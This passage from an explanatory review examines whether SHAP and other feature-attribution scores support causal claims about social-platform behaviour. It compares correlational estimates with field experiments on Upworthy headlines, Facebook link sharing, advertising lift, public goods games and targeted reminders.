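Wang and colleagues, whose simulations appeared in the previous section, also reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, to see how often researchers turn model explanations into claims about the world. Of these papers, 97.8 per cent ranked features by strength and 75.4 per cent interpreted their direction. Both practices are legitimate as long as the claims are about the model.

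In 42.5 per cent of the papers, or about 77 of 181, the reviewers found that researchers had treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. The rate was 16.1 per cent (about nine papers) among the 56 in leading journals and about 54 per cent (about 68 papers) among the other 125. Stricter refereeing may explain the gap, though leading journals may also attract more careful researchers.

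Human coders read the papers with help from a language model, and the team then settled disagreements. Some of the typical claims they list are plainly causal, such as that a positive SHAP value shows a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Others are milder, such as that SHAP values can be used to rank the relevant features for an outcome. The 42.5 per cent therefore covers both causal claims and claims of association, and a claim of association can be correct where a causal one would be wrong. The share of papers that make causal claims must be lower, but the review doesn't report it.

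The review covers business research in general, so its percentages may not hold for studies of social platforms. But all the platform studies above except *AraEngage* show the same shift in wording, describing features at some point as driving or influencing behaviour. This includes the brand study and the counselling study, which also warn readers that their findings are associations.

### Exploration as a defence

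Researchers can reasonably reply that they use the scores only to generate hypotheses. A platform has hundreds of features, and nobody can run an experiment on each. A flexible model can pick out patterns that theory didn't suggest, and researchers can then test the most promising ones. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend this use. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method for measuring how a treatment's effect varies between cases. They also cite Senoner and colleagues, who used SHAP to relate production settings to manufacturing quality, then checked the results in a real application.

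The defence is strongest for combinations of features, which a table of simple correlations would miss. Zha and Chang found that a funny caption went with more views when the video was clearly a meme, but made no discernible difference otherwise. A creator could test this specific idea, and a test is necessary because their own follow-up regression on the SHAP values associated humour with more views whether or not the video looked like a meme.

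The scores are less useful for choosing which single features to test. In the simulations by Flaxman and colleagues described earlier, SHAP and permutation importance tracked the true effects no better than simple correlations did. Researchers who test only the highest-ranked features will also miss causes like the notifications in the calculation above, which score almost nothing compared with the user's past sharing. They would do better to list the things the platform can change and measure each one's association with the outcome, whatever its score. If they do use SHAP rankings, they can at least check whether several accurate models agree on them.

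The defence also depends on what researchers accept as a test. Wang and colleagues approve of a study by Feng and colleagues that compared a SHAP ranking with existing theories about celebrities' visual appeal. Agreement with theory is weak confirmation, since researchers can often find a plausible theory for either result. Agreement with earlier observational studies can also be weak, because the same confounder could produce both results. For example, the brand study supports its hashtag finding with an earlier study in which posts with more hashtags also did better. Causal forests are a stronger check because they adjust for recorded confounders, though not for unrecorded ones.

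### SHAP as an alternative to regression

Some researchers go further and propose machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS", a phrase that Wang and colleagues quote from a 2023 paper by Berger. OLS (ordinary least squares) is the standard form of linear regression, and the argument for replacing it is that relationships in behavioural data are rarely linear. In the brand study, linear regression explained 35 per cent of the variance and boosted trees explained 82 per cent. In *AraEngage*, a form of linear regression explained 23 per cent and a random forest explained 38 per cent. A coefficient from a badly fitting line can mislead even as a description. Most regressions in social science also use observational data, so the objection that SHAP values aren't causal applies to many of them too.

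The argument is correct that regression is not inherently better than other methods at revealing causes. But the brand study's comparison overstates the benefit of a more flexible model. A linear regression with a separate baseline for each brand could match the 69 per cent that brand identity explains by itself, so much of the boosted trees' advantage may come from recognising brands rather than from finding curved relationships.

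A regression coefficient estimates how much the outcome differs per unit of one feature between cases that are alike on a list of other features. The analyst chooses that list, so she can leave out mediators and justify the features she includes. In the usual SHAP study, she gives the model every available column, and training determines how credit for the predictions is divided among them.

Zha and Chang try to make SHAP values easier to read by combining them into something like regression coefficients. For each feature, they multiply each case's SHAP value by the feature's centred value and add up the results. The sign of the total shows whether higher values of the feature raise or lower the prediction. In a linear model, however, the average of these products is the feature's weight times its variance. If special effects and text overlays had the same weight but special effects had twice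 the variance, special effects would get a coefficient twice as large. A reader who took the numbers for ordinary coefficients would wrongly conclude that adding special effects changes the prediction more than adding text does.

Researchers who want flexibility can estimate the same effect as the regression but use machine learning to adjust for the other variables, as double machine learning does. For hashtags, this would mean comparing posts by the same brand with similar images, text and timing. Unrecorded promotion could still bias the estimate. A brand could avoid that problem by choosing at random which of its next 200 posts get three extra hashtags, and deciding which posts to promote without checking which ones were chosen.

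## Field experiments that check the correlational reading

Some researchers have used experiments much larger than a brand's next 200 posts, in which a platform or publisher randomly changed what people saw. They estimated the effect from the experiment, estimated it again from non-random data, and compared the two answers. These studies mostly test the associations that attributions rest on, not SHAP or permutation importance themselves. One exception is *Anticipating Attention*, in which Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde measured the importance of headline features in a model trained on publishers' experiments. These comparisons still matter for interpreting SHAP values, because most models of social behaviour learn their associations from the same kind of non-random data.

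### Headlines

Upworthy, an American site known for viral stories, tested its headlines from 2013 to 2015. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* explains that editors wrote several headlines for an article and the site showed each visitor one of them at random. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the public archive of these tests holds 32,487 experiments, each with 2 to 24 versions. The archive records how many people saw each version and how many clicked.

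Researchers can use such an archive in two ways. They can compare headlines for the same article, which visitors saw at random, or they can compare headlines for different articles, which is all that a researcher without experiments could do. An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a site publishes equal numbers of disaster stories and feel-good stories:

| | Click rate, neutral headline | Click rate, negative headline | Share of headlines that are negative |
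|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster stories | 2.0% | 1.8% | 80% |
| Feel-good stories | 1.0% | 0.8% | 20% |

Negative wording lowers the click rate by 0.2 percentage points for either kind of story. But negative headlines have an average click rate of 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for neutral ones, because most of them belong to the more popular disaster stories. A model trained on headlines alone would learn that negative wording goes with more clicks, and its SHAP values for negative wording would be positive. If feel-good stories were the more popular kind, the same habit among editors would make negative wording seem to lower the click rate by 0.8 points instead of 0.2.

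Akshina Banerjee and Oleg Urminsky (2026) made this comparison on real headlines in the working paper *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable*. They used 7,797 Upworthy experiments with 45,674 headlines, and 153,787 experiments from 398 news outlets with 416,009 headlines. Banerjee explains that in a closely related project, the correlational analysis excludes the experimental variation, while the causal analysis uses only that variation.

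Across 50 language constructs (measured qualities of wording), the correlational and experimental estimates had opposite signs 20 to 50 per cent of the time, where chance alone would give 50 per cent. Some of the disagreement could be noise, because the two signs will differ half the time for any construct that has no effect. If 40 per cent of the constructs had no effect and the correlations were right about all the others, the signs would still disagree 20 per cent of the time. Noise is less likely to explain the upper end of the range.

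The correlations underestimated the causal effects in one dataset and overestimated them in the other, so a researcher would need experiments to find out which way to correct a correlational estimate. If the bias were always in the same direction, a reader could treat the estimate as an upper or lower limit.

Platform fixed effects, a standard correction, did not remove the bias. They give each outlet its own baseline, which limits comparisons to headlines from the same outlet. In the invented example, both kinds of story appear on one site, so a baseline for the site would change nothing. The furniture study's check, which subtracted each brand's average from its posts, has the same limitation. It accounts for differences between brands but not between one brand's sales announcements and its other posts.

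Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, took a broad set of constructs from previous research and industry advice, had people check that the text measures captured them, and tested them on Upworthy's experiments. The wording affected clicks overall, but not always in the direction that the research and advice predicted.

An experiment's result may also hold only for one audience. In the Michigan Ross interview *Words Matter*, Banerjee says that negative wording sometimes raises clicks in headline tests and sometimes backfires. Her further work suggests that it helps when readers want entertainment and can hurt when they want credible information. Upworthy's experiments, like its correlations, could therefore mislead a publisher of financial news.

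### What the headline experiments randomised

The Upworthy Research Archive describes the randomised units as packages of a headline and an image, so Upworthy did not randomise single features of headlines. Random assignment ensures that similar visitors saw each package, but two packages can differ in their image and in their headline's length, tone and topic at the same time.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) illustrates this for a single feature, whether a headline is a question. After dropping faulty tests, the study had 3,603 pairs of headlines, of which only 417 differed in this feature. It describes the result as the effect of a question headline as a whole. If Upworthy's editors tended to write questions that were also shorter, part of the measured effect is due to length. So the experimental estimates, though a much better standard than the correlations,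 don't isolate the effect of a single feature.

Pooling many tests is necessary because each one is small. The median version in those pairs had 3,178 views. At a click rate of 1 per cent, the difference between two such versions has a standard error of about 0.25 points. A single test could therefore reliably detect only an effect of about 0.7 points or more, 70 per cent of the click rate. Pooling 417 tests reduces the standard error to about 0.012 points.

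In a correction published in 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22 per cent, may not have been properly randomised. All of them ran between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The evidence was that versions in the same test had unequal numbers of views. The site's software chose a version at random for each visitor, but the researchers believe that a cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic, then served the same version to everyone for a while. One headline might therefore have been shown in the morning and another at night, which makes the time of day a possible confounder.

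Matias and colleagues advise researchers to omit these tests from causal analyses. According to the archive's website, its team worked with the researchers who wrote six peer-reviewed studies and found that no earlier results were materially affected. The fault can't fully explain Banerjee and Urminsky's 2026 result, because they also found bias in the experiments from other outlets.

### Seeing a friend's link on Facebook

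Matias and colleagues thank Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson for alerting them to the imbalance. Eckles had earlier studied how much of the association between friends' behaviour is due to influence, the question raised by the link-sharing examples. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) returned to the Facebook experiment by Bakshy and colleagues described at the start.

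In the experiment, Facebook picked a small percentage of user-link pairs with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an identifier into an effectively random number. For each of these pairs, it left friends' posts sharing the link out of the user's News Feed. Facebook recorded both the withheld and the delivered posts, so the researchers could compare users who saw a friend's post with users who would have seen one if it had not been withheld.

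Users who saw the post shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time, compared with 0.019 per cent for users from whom Facebook withheld the post. Seeing the post thus made sharing 6.8 times as likely (95 per cent interval 6.5 to 7.0). This is the effect of the whole post, and much of it may come from learning that the link exists rather than from a friend's example.

Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million ordinary pairs in which the user had not been exposed to a friend's share of the link. Users in this group shared the link 0.0046 per cent of the time. A researcher without the experiment would have concluded that a friend's post made sharing 28.5 times as likely, an overestimate of 320 per cent.

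Neither control group saw a friend's post, but one shared the links 4.2 times as often as the other. This gap measures the combined strength of homophily, shared surroundings and any past influence between friends. Multiplying it by the true effect gives the naive ratio, 4.2 × 6.8 = 28.5.

The error looks small in percentage points but larger as a share of exposed users' sharing. The naive estimate is 0.126 percentage points, and the true effect is 0.111. The estimate could never exceed 0.130, the sharing rate among exposed users, so Eckles and Bakshy note that the naive analysis hardly improves on attributing all sharing to friends' posts. A designer who relied on it would conclude that withholding the posts prevents about 96 per cent of these users' shares, when the true figure is about 85 per cent.

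### Adjusting with propensity scores

Unexposed users who resemble the exposed ones make a better comparison group. With thousands of recorded variables, however, hardly any two users match on all of them. The usual solution is to match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability of exposure given everything recorded about the case:

e(X) = Pr(exposed to a friend's share | X).

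The statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the method in 1983. If exposure is as good as random among users with the same X, it is also as good as random among users with the same e(X), so balancing the score is enough. The method requires that X account for every common cause of exposure and sharing, and that every kind of user have some chance of being exposed and some chance of not being.

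Eckles and Bakshy applied the method separately to links from each website:

1. Train a model to predict which pairs of user and link were exposed. They used logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients.
2. Sort the pairs by predicted probability and cut the list into many strata.
3. Within each stratum, calculate how often the unexposed users shared the link.
4. Average these rates, weighting each stratum by its number of exposed pairs.

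The result estimates how often the exposed users would have shared without the friend's post. Suppose there are only two strata, and unexposed users share 2 links per 10,000 in the high stratum and 0.2 in the low one. If 90 per cent of unexposed users are in the low stratum, their plain average is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38 per 10,000. If 80 per cent of exposed users are in the high stratum, the reweighted average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.64. In this example, the naive comparison would overstate the effect of exposure, measured as a ratio, by a factor of more than four.

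The method's success depended on which variables the researchers included:

| Variables used for adjustment | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general account activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Past shares from 3,703 other websites | 13.1 | 92% |
| Age, gender and past shares from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 | 10% |
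| Experiment | 6.8 | |

Many tables of predictors are full of measures of general account activity, such as the number of friends, days active, posts, comments, likes and links shared. Adjusting for these measures left most of the bias in place. Adjusting for past shares from the same website, counted over the six months before the experiment, removed about 90 per cent of it. Using the full set of features removed 97 per cent and gave an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

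Shalizi and Thomas had shown that adjusting for a person's own past behaviour doesn't in general remove the confounding from homophily. The experiment's results are consistent with this, since some overestimation remained, but they also show that the remainder can be small. A user's record of sharing from a newspaper's site measures her taste for that newspaper fairly directly, and her friends are likely to have the same taste. Age and gender are only loosely related to it.

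The correction worked for popular websites. Eckles and Bakshy divided the sites into five groups by how many users had shared from them before the study. In the least popular group, every method of adjustment gave about the same badly biased answer. Few users had any history with these sites, so the most useful variable was zero for almost everyone. The overall result looks better because the most popular tenth of the sites accounted for more than 58 per cent of exposures.

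This limit matters for research on how new behaviour spreads, such as people first using a product or first posting about a rumour. Eckles and Bakshy also caution that they studied only one kind of behaviour, on one platform. They contrast link sharing with obesity, which would spread through social networks over years and through many habits that a log of past obesity would not capture.

The design is stronger than most earlier comparisons. In the best-known one, from 1986, LaLonde tested methods for evaluating a job-training programme using comparison groups from separate surveys, so the estimates could differ from the experimental results because of the surveys instead of the adjustment. On Facebook, both control groups came from the same population of users and links, and the researchers measured everything in the same way, so the discrepancies must come mainly from how users came to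 be exposed.

### Advertising and double machine learning

A similar comparison for advertising had a much worse result. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook kept a random control group from seeing the campaign. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.3 million users.

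In the test group, 77 per cent of users saw at least one of the campaign's ads. To imitate a campaign run without an experiment, the researchers discarded the control group and compared users in the test group who saw an ad with those who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, number of friends, interests, recent purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond.

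One of their two methods was propensity scores, with neural networks in place of logistic regression. The other was double machine learning, which Dillon and colleagues used in the customer-retention simulation. Its logic is easiest to see in a simple model:

Y = θT + g(X) + noise,

where T is exposure to the ad, Y is the outcome, X is the set of recorded features, and θ is the effect. The function g can have any shape. Let m(X) be the average exposure of users with features X, which is again the propensity score, and let ℓ(X) be their average outcome. Averaging the equation over users with the same X gives ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X). Subtracting this from the first equation leaves

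Y − ℓ(X) = θ(T − m(X)) + noise.

The unknown function g no longer appears. The method uses two models to estimate ℓ and m, subtracts their predictions, and fits a line to what is left. The slope of that line is θ.

The method needs both models because flexible models are always somewhat wrong. Training methods that favour simple models shrink some real relationships towards zero, and an analyst who relied on a single model of the outcome would carry this error straight into the effect. With two models, let a(X) be the error in ℓ and b(X) the error in m. The slope then misses θ by

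(average of a × b − θ × average of b²) / (average of (T − m(X) − b)²).

Each term in the numerator is the product of two errors, so if both models' errors shrink to a tenth of their size, the bias shrinks to about a hundredth.

A model that has partly memorised its training cases also distorts the slope, because it leaves too little unexplained in those cases. Analysts therefore train the models on one part of the data, calculate the leftovers on the other, and then swap the parts.

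Neither step helps with a common cause missing from X, such as customers' need for the product in the retention simulation. Its influence remains in both sets of leftovers, so the estimate is biased, and more data makes it more precise without removing the bias.

Gordon and colleagues report the results as lift, the percentage by which an ad raises the number of people who take some action. The table gives the median across campaigns.

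| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases and other final steps | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than propensity scores but still overestimated the median lift by a factor of about three to five. If a campaign's viewers make 1,050 purchases and the ads caused 50 of them, the true lift is 5 per cent. An analyst who believed the lift was 24 per cent would credit the ads with about 200 purchases.

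Both methods' estimates were closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. They were also closer when a smaller share of the test group saw the ads, which left more unexposed users for comparison. These patterns help an advertiser guess when an estimate is worse than usual, but not correct it. The advertisers in the sample had chosen to run experiments, so the lifts may differ for advertisers who never do.

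### What decided exposure

Gordon and colleagues describe the failure as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction that takes account of the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond, and the ad's relevance. The predictions change continually. Suppose a woman starts planning a holiday on Tuesday. An airline's ad begins to win auctions for space in her feed, and on Thursday she books a flight she would have booked anyway. To adjust for this, an analyst would need to know what the system predicted in each auction on Tuesday, which auctions the airline's ad entered and won, and whether the ad was displayed after each win.

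Platforms usually don't keep these records for measuring ads. Facebook probably holds billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and the researchers doubt that any company could justify the cost of storage. In 2021, Tunuguntla built a bidding system that kept the auction data. Gordon and colleagues report that this method accurately recovered the effect found in an experiment. This is only one test, and of a different method, but it supports their diagnosis.

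For shared links, exposure depended largely on what a user's friends had posted. Friends' tastes in websites are fairly stable, and the user's own record over six months reflected them. The least popular websites provide a check on this explanation, because the platform, users and statistical method were the same but that record was missing. The adjustment failed for those websites.

| Study | What decided who saw what | What the researchers could record | Result of adjustment |
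|---|---|---|---|
| Links from popular sites | Mainly friends' tastes | The user's past shares from the site | Most of the bias removed |
| Links from little-known sites | Mainly friends' tastes | Almost no history with the site | Large bias remained |
| Ads | Auctions with changing predictions | User features, but not each auction | Large bias remained |
| Headlines | Editors' judgement of each story | The outlet and the wording | Bias remained |

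Errors in adjustment also matter more when the true effect is small. Even the best adjustment for shared links underestimated by about 9 per cent how often exposed users would have shared without the friend's post. That hardly matters when the post multiplies sharing by 6.8. But if an ad raises purchases by 5 per cent, the same error in the baseline gives an estimated lift of 1.05/0.91 − 1, or about 15 per cent, which is three times the true figure.

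By the same arithmetic, the median estimates from double machine learning correspond to baselines roughly 15 to 30 per cent too low. The adjustment for ads was therefore worse than the best adjustment for links, but much of the difference in the final estimates arises because ads have small effects. Most changes to a post's wording or timing probably have small effects too, so an analysis that can show that friends' posts matter could still be useless for choosing between two headlines.

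Most of the attribution studies in the previous section lack an account's record with the same kind of post, the kind of variable that made adjustment work. Verdolotti and colleagues do have users' past reposts of low-credibility links, the closest equivalent to past shares from the same website. They could use that record to help estimate the effect of something else, such as a warning prompt, if some users had received one.

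### One effect or a ranking of features

Eckles and Bakshy chose one cause in advance, exposure to a friend's post, and measured the other variables before the exposure. They used the 3,719 variables, including past shares, only to find comparable users and did not interpret any of them as causes. A SHAP ranking would divide credit between past shares and exposure, and a reader might take a high score for past shares to mean that they were the cause.

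Unstable scores also matter less when the aim is to estimate one effect. Two propensity models might give quite different weights to past shares from two similar newspapers, as Models A and B did with past shares and likes. If both models sort users into the same strata, they produce the same estimate of the effect of a friend's post, even though they would rank the newspapers differently.

Ranking all the columns in the table by causal effect would require a separate set of adjustment variables for each one. Adjusting for past shares did the most to correct the estimate for friends' posts, but it could bias an estimate of the effect of being active on Facebook more often, because people who are active on more days have more opportunities to share links.

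Each estimate would also need its own check. The experiment on shared links randomised exposure to friends' posts, so it can't confirm an estimate of the effect of age, activity or past sharing. The 663 advertising experiments each measured the effect of a campaign, but none measured the effect of changing any of the 5,000 user features.

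## Attribution when the features themselves were randomised

An experimenter who wants to rank many features by their effects can set all of them at random. Suppose a platform randomly chose how many notifications each user got and, separately, how to order each user's feed. Users' interests, habits and friends couldn't have influenced either feature, so neither would share a hidden cause with what users did next. In the earlier example of past likes, the model's weight of 0.5 came entirely from users' unrecorded interest. If the platform could randomly set how many posts each user liked, likes would be unrelated to interest, and the best model would give them their true weight of zero.

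When experimenters randomise each feature separately, the features are independent, so shuffling one creates no impossible cases, and marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The experimenters set every feature, so no feature in the table can be a mediator or a collider for another. If the table contains only such features, an accurate model's average response to each one estimates that feature's causal effect, within the range of values tested.

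### Punishment in public goods games

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) came close to this ideal. According to MIT Sloan (2026), the study, since published in *Science*, is the first empirical demonstration of integrative experiment design, in which researchers vary many factors at once.

In each round, every player gets 20 coins and decides how many to put in a shared fund. The game multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players. In a group of four with a multiplier of 2, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every player, so the group gains one coin and the contributor loses half a coin. In some games, players can then pay to take coins away from one another. This punishment discourages free-riding, but both players lose coins.

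The researchers varied 14 features of the game, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30), whether players could chat, and whether their coins started in their pockets or in the fund. The first wave had 335 games, with 320 combinations of settings spread evenly over the possibilities. The second had 417 games using 20 new, randomly chosen designs, each with and without punishment. In total, 7,100 people took part. The researchers could separate nearly all the features, unlike in Upworthy's headline tests, which changed several features of a package at once.

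In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' coins. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything. In the second wave, its effect on earnings ranged from a 44 per cent fall in one design to a 29 per cent rise in another.

To predict these differences, Alsobay and colleagues trained five types of model on 150 matched pairs of games from the first wave. Each model predicted a group's efficiency with punishment, meaning its earnings as a share of what full cooperation would bring. The inputs were the game's design and the efficiency of another group that had played the same design without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It also included products of pairs of features.

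On the 20 new designs, the elastic net had an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.38 for ordinary regression. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the results. The academics' average forecast had an R² of 0.02 and the laypeople's 0.05, and no individual beat the model. However, 20 designs are a small test, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. The model's error was 68 per cent of the error from always guessing the first wave's average, with a 95 per cent interval from 53 to 90 per cent.

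### What the scores show about the games

The researchers computed permutation importance on the 20 new designs, shuffling each feature 30 times and measuring the rise in the model's root mean squared error. They computed SHAP values on the first-wave experiments to see the direction of each feature's contribution, then plotted the main interactions.

| Feature | Rise in error when shuffled | Relation to efficiency with punishment |
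|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Higher |
| Coins start in the fund | 18% | Higher if players can withdraw any amount, lower if they must withdraw all or nothing |
| More rounds | 11.5% | Higher, but only with chat |
| Players can reward each other | 4.6% | Higher |

Chat ranked first in all five models. Shuffling the chat column raises the elastic net's error from 4.5 to about 7.2, which is worse than the 6.6 from guessing the average. The players didn't choose whether their group had a chat window, so friendliness can't explain the link between chat and cooperation. In data from a real platform it could, because communities that talk a lot might also be friendlier.

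The size of the score is harder to interpret because one of the model's inputs, the efficiency of the group without punishment, was not randomised. It depends on the design, including chat. Suppose chat raises efficiency by 4 points without punishment and by 10 points with it, and the model gives the no-punishment result a weight of 0.5. The model then attributes 2 of the 10 points to that result and 8 to chat. Those 8 points match neither chat's effect on efficiency with punishment, which is 10, nor the amount by which chat improves the effect of punishment, which is 6.

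The five models rank the features below chat differently, so that part of the ranking depends partly on which model the analyst prefers. The published error bars reflect only the random shuffles, not the choice of 20 designs or the small training set. With 20 designs, even independently chosen features will typically have a correlation of about 0.2 by chance. The researchers also tied the return on each contributed coin to group size. In a group of two the return is always at least 0.5, but in a group of 20 it can be below 0.1. Shuffling can therefore give a group of two a return of 0.1, which never happened in the experiment and would turn a contributed coin into a fifth of a coin between the two members.

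Low scores are uncertain too. The number of coins a punished player loses for each coin the punisher spends scored close to zero, although it seems likely to matter. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the strength of punishment, or that the model may have learned chance patterns in the training data.

### From the games to a platform

Even exact scores would depend on the mix of games the researchers chose to run. Testing games of 1 to 10 rounds instead of 1 to 30 would cut the variance of game length from about 75 to 8. If every extra round had the same effect, the permutation importance of game length, measured in squared error, would fall by a factor of about nine.

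Interactions between features also make the scores depend on the mix of conditions in the experiment. Suppose game length matters only when players can chat, and half of the games have chat. On a platform where everyone can chat, the importance of length would be twice as high. Chat would score zero because it never varies, even though removing it could do great damage.

The effects themselves may also differ. The players were strangers from online research panels, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, playing for small sums. Users of a social platform have reputations, can leave, and punish each other with insults or blocks instead of deducting coins. The researchers cite earlier studies in which the effect of punishment varied substantially between populations.

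Players can also do things the experiment wasn't designed for. In one first-wave game, 15 players used the chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding each other, and reached an efficiency of 27, where full cooperation scores 1. The researchers excluded this game as an outlier. The game suggests that chat and rewards together can have effects far outside the range the model learned.

### Who will act, and whom a reminder changes

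Platforms often want to choose people instead of settings. A model can predict who is likely to act, but a platform with a limited number of reminders needs to know whose behaviour a reminder would change. For someone with characteristics x, this is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the reminder and Y(0) the outcome without it. An ordinary predictive model trained on people who got no reminder estimates only the average of Y(0).

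*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) compared the two approaches in an experiment on more than 53,000 community college students in New York. Randomly chosen students received extra texts and e-mails reminding them to renew their federal financial aid applications. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37 per cent.

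The researchers then asked which half of the 2017 students a college should remind if it couldn't remind everyone. One rule started with the students least likely to file without a reminder, who seem to need it most. Another used a causal forest, whose trees split students into groups so that the difference in filing between reminded and unreminded students varies as much as possible across groups.

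A third rule assumed that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing. Adding 0.27, for example, raises a 50 per cent chance by 6.7 percentage points, but a 5 per cent chance by only 1.4 and a 90 per cent chance by 2.2. The rule therefore favoured students whose chance of filing was near 50 per cent.

Because reminders had been assigned at random, the researchers could evaluate these rules without running a new experiment. Among the students a rule would select, some had received reminders and others had not, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows what the rule would achieve. To keep the test fair, the researchers built each rule on nine-tenths of the students and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been used for testing.

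| Students reminded first | Share of the full gain from reminding half |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Highest effect, by causal forest | 68% (interval 60 to 77) |
| Middling chance of filing | About 75% (interval 67 to 84) |

Giving priority to the students least likely to file worked less well than reminding students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a weak nudge works best on students who are already close to filing. The best rule used the prediction of who would file, but without the experiment, a college would not have known how to use that prediction and could easily have chosen the worst rule.

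*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets and found that the relation between people's baseline risk and the effect of help varied by field, so people at medium risk aren't always the best to target. When the aim was the largest total benefit, targeting by estimated effects did at least as well as targeting by risk, even with fairly severe confounding in the estimates. The advantage shrank when the aim gave more weight to people at high risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that there can be strong moral reasons to help those at greatest risk first, even if others would benefit more.

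### Which Twitter users respond to attention

In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) studied a similar question about people who post, using a 2021 experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks, Twitter showed posts from a randomly chosen third of these users to more people by multiplying the posts' relevance scores by 16. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. Over the following two weeks, they spent about six minutes longer on the platform, an increase of 1 per cent.

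Twitter randomised the boost but not the engagement, which depends on other users. To estimate the effect of engagement, the researchers had to assume that the boost affected later activity only through engagement. Boosted users may also have gained followers. The researchers found no sign that this biased their results, but they couldn't rule it out.

Dividing the extra time by the extra engagement gives 0.013 minutes, or less than one second, per like, retweet or reply. The researchers' preferred method, an extension of double machine learning that lets the effect vary between users, gives an average of 8.4 seconds. The estimates probably differ because the simple ratio gives most weight to popular users, who gained the most engagement from the boost and may care little about one more like.

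The estimated response was small for most users, but averaged 2.36 minutes for the most responsive 1 per cent. The researchers calculated the effect of Twitter giving one more engagement to each of about 48,700 users. Choosing the users with the highest estimated response would add 114,894 minutes. Choosing the most active users would add 29,605 minutes. Choosing the least active, which was close to an approach Twitter was using at the time, would add 6,102.

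This comparison is weaker than the one in the student experiment, because Mummalaneni and colleagues used the same estimates to choose the users and to calculate the gains. They acknowledge that errors in the estimates carry over into the gains. In the extreme case, every user would have the same true response of 0.14 minutes, and the estimates would differ only because of normally distributed errors with the observed standard deviation of 0.52. The top 1 per cent would still appear to gain about 1.5 minutes each. A new experiment that boosted the selected users at random would show how much of the advantage is real.

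### SHAP values for a treatment effect

Researchers can apply SHAP to a model of τ(x) as they would to any other model. The values then divide up the difference between one person's estimated effect and the average effect. The resulting feature ranking can be very different from that of a model of the outcome. Brockschmidt and colleagues simulate a treatment whose effect is 1 + 3M², where M is a recorded trait. A second trait, C, influences both the outcome and who gets the treatment, so it helps to predict the outcome. But C adds the same amount to the outcome with and without treatment, so it cancels out of the effect and has no importance in an accurate effect model.

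A high SHAP value in an effect model identifies a trait that accompanies a strong response. Suppose a platform randomises a reminder whose effect on sharing is 1 + Z, where Z is again a user's unrecorded interest in a topic. Past likes X equal Z plus noise of the same variance. The best estimate of the effect from past likes is then 1 + 0.5X, and a user with X = 2 gets a SHAP value of 1.0 for her likes. It makes sense for the platform to send her the reminder. But getting her to like more posts wouldn't make the reminder work better, because her likes only reflect her interest. Randomising the reminder ensures a fair comparison between users who got it and similar users who didn't, but it doesn't randomise their likes.

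In *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) applied SHAP to a causal forest that estimated how much an extra year of education raises Australians' incomes. They found higher estimated returns for men and for the middle-aged. They note that even if an experiment had randomised the school-leaving age, differences in the effect by gender or occupation would still be correlational. They also question whether SHAP suits causal forests, because these forests use their trees to find similar cases instead of adding up the trees' predictions.

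The Twitter results show how confusing such attributions can be. The final model is linear and gives account age a slightly negative coefficient, so older accounts would get negative SHAP values for their age. Yet the most responsive 1 per cent of users have a median account age of 2,005 days, against 1,325 for other users. The two results are compatible because account age is correlated with other features in the model. Mummalaneni and colleagues advise platforms to use the overall profile of responsive users, since the aim is to find these users and not to explain why they respond.

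The coefficient for users in Mexico is by far the largest, at 1.94 minutes. That alone would bring an otherwise average user close to the 2.12 minutes needed to enter the top 1 per cent. The coefficient could reflect local events during the experiment or some unrecorded habit, and Twitter couldn't use it to make anyone else more responsive.

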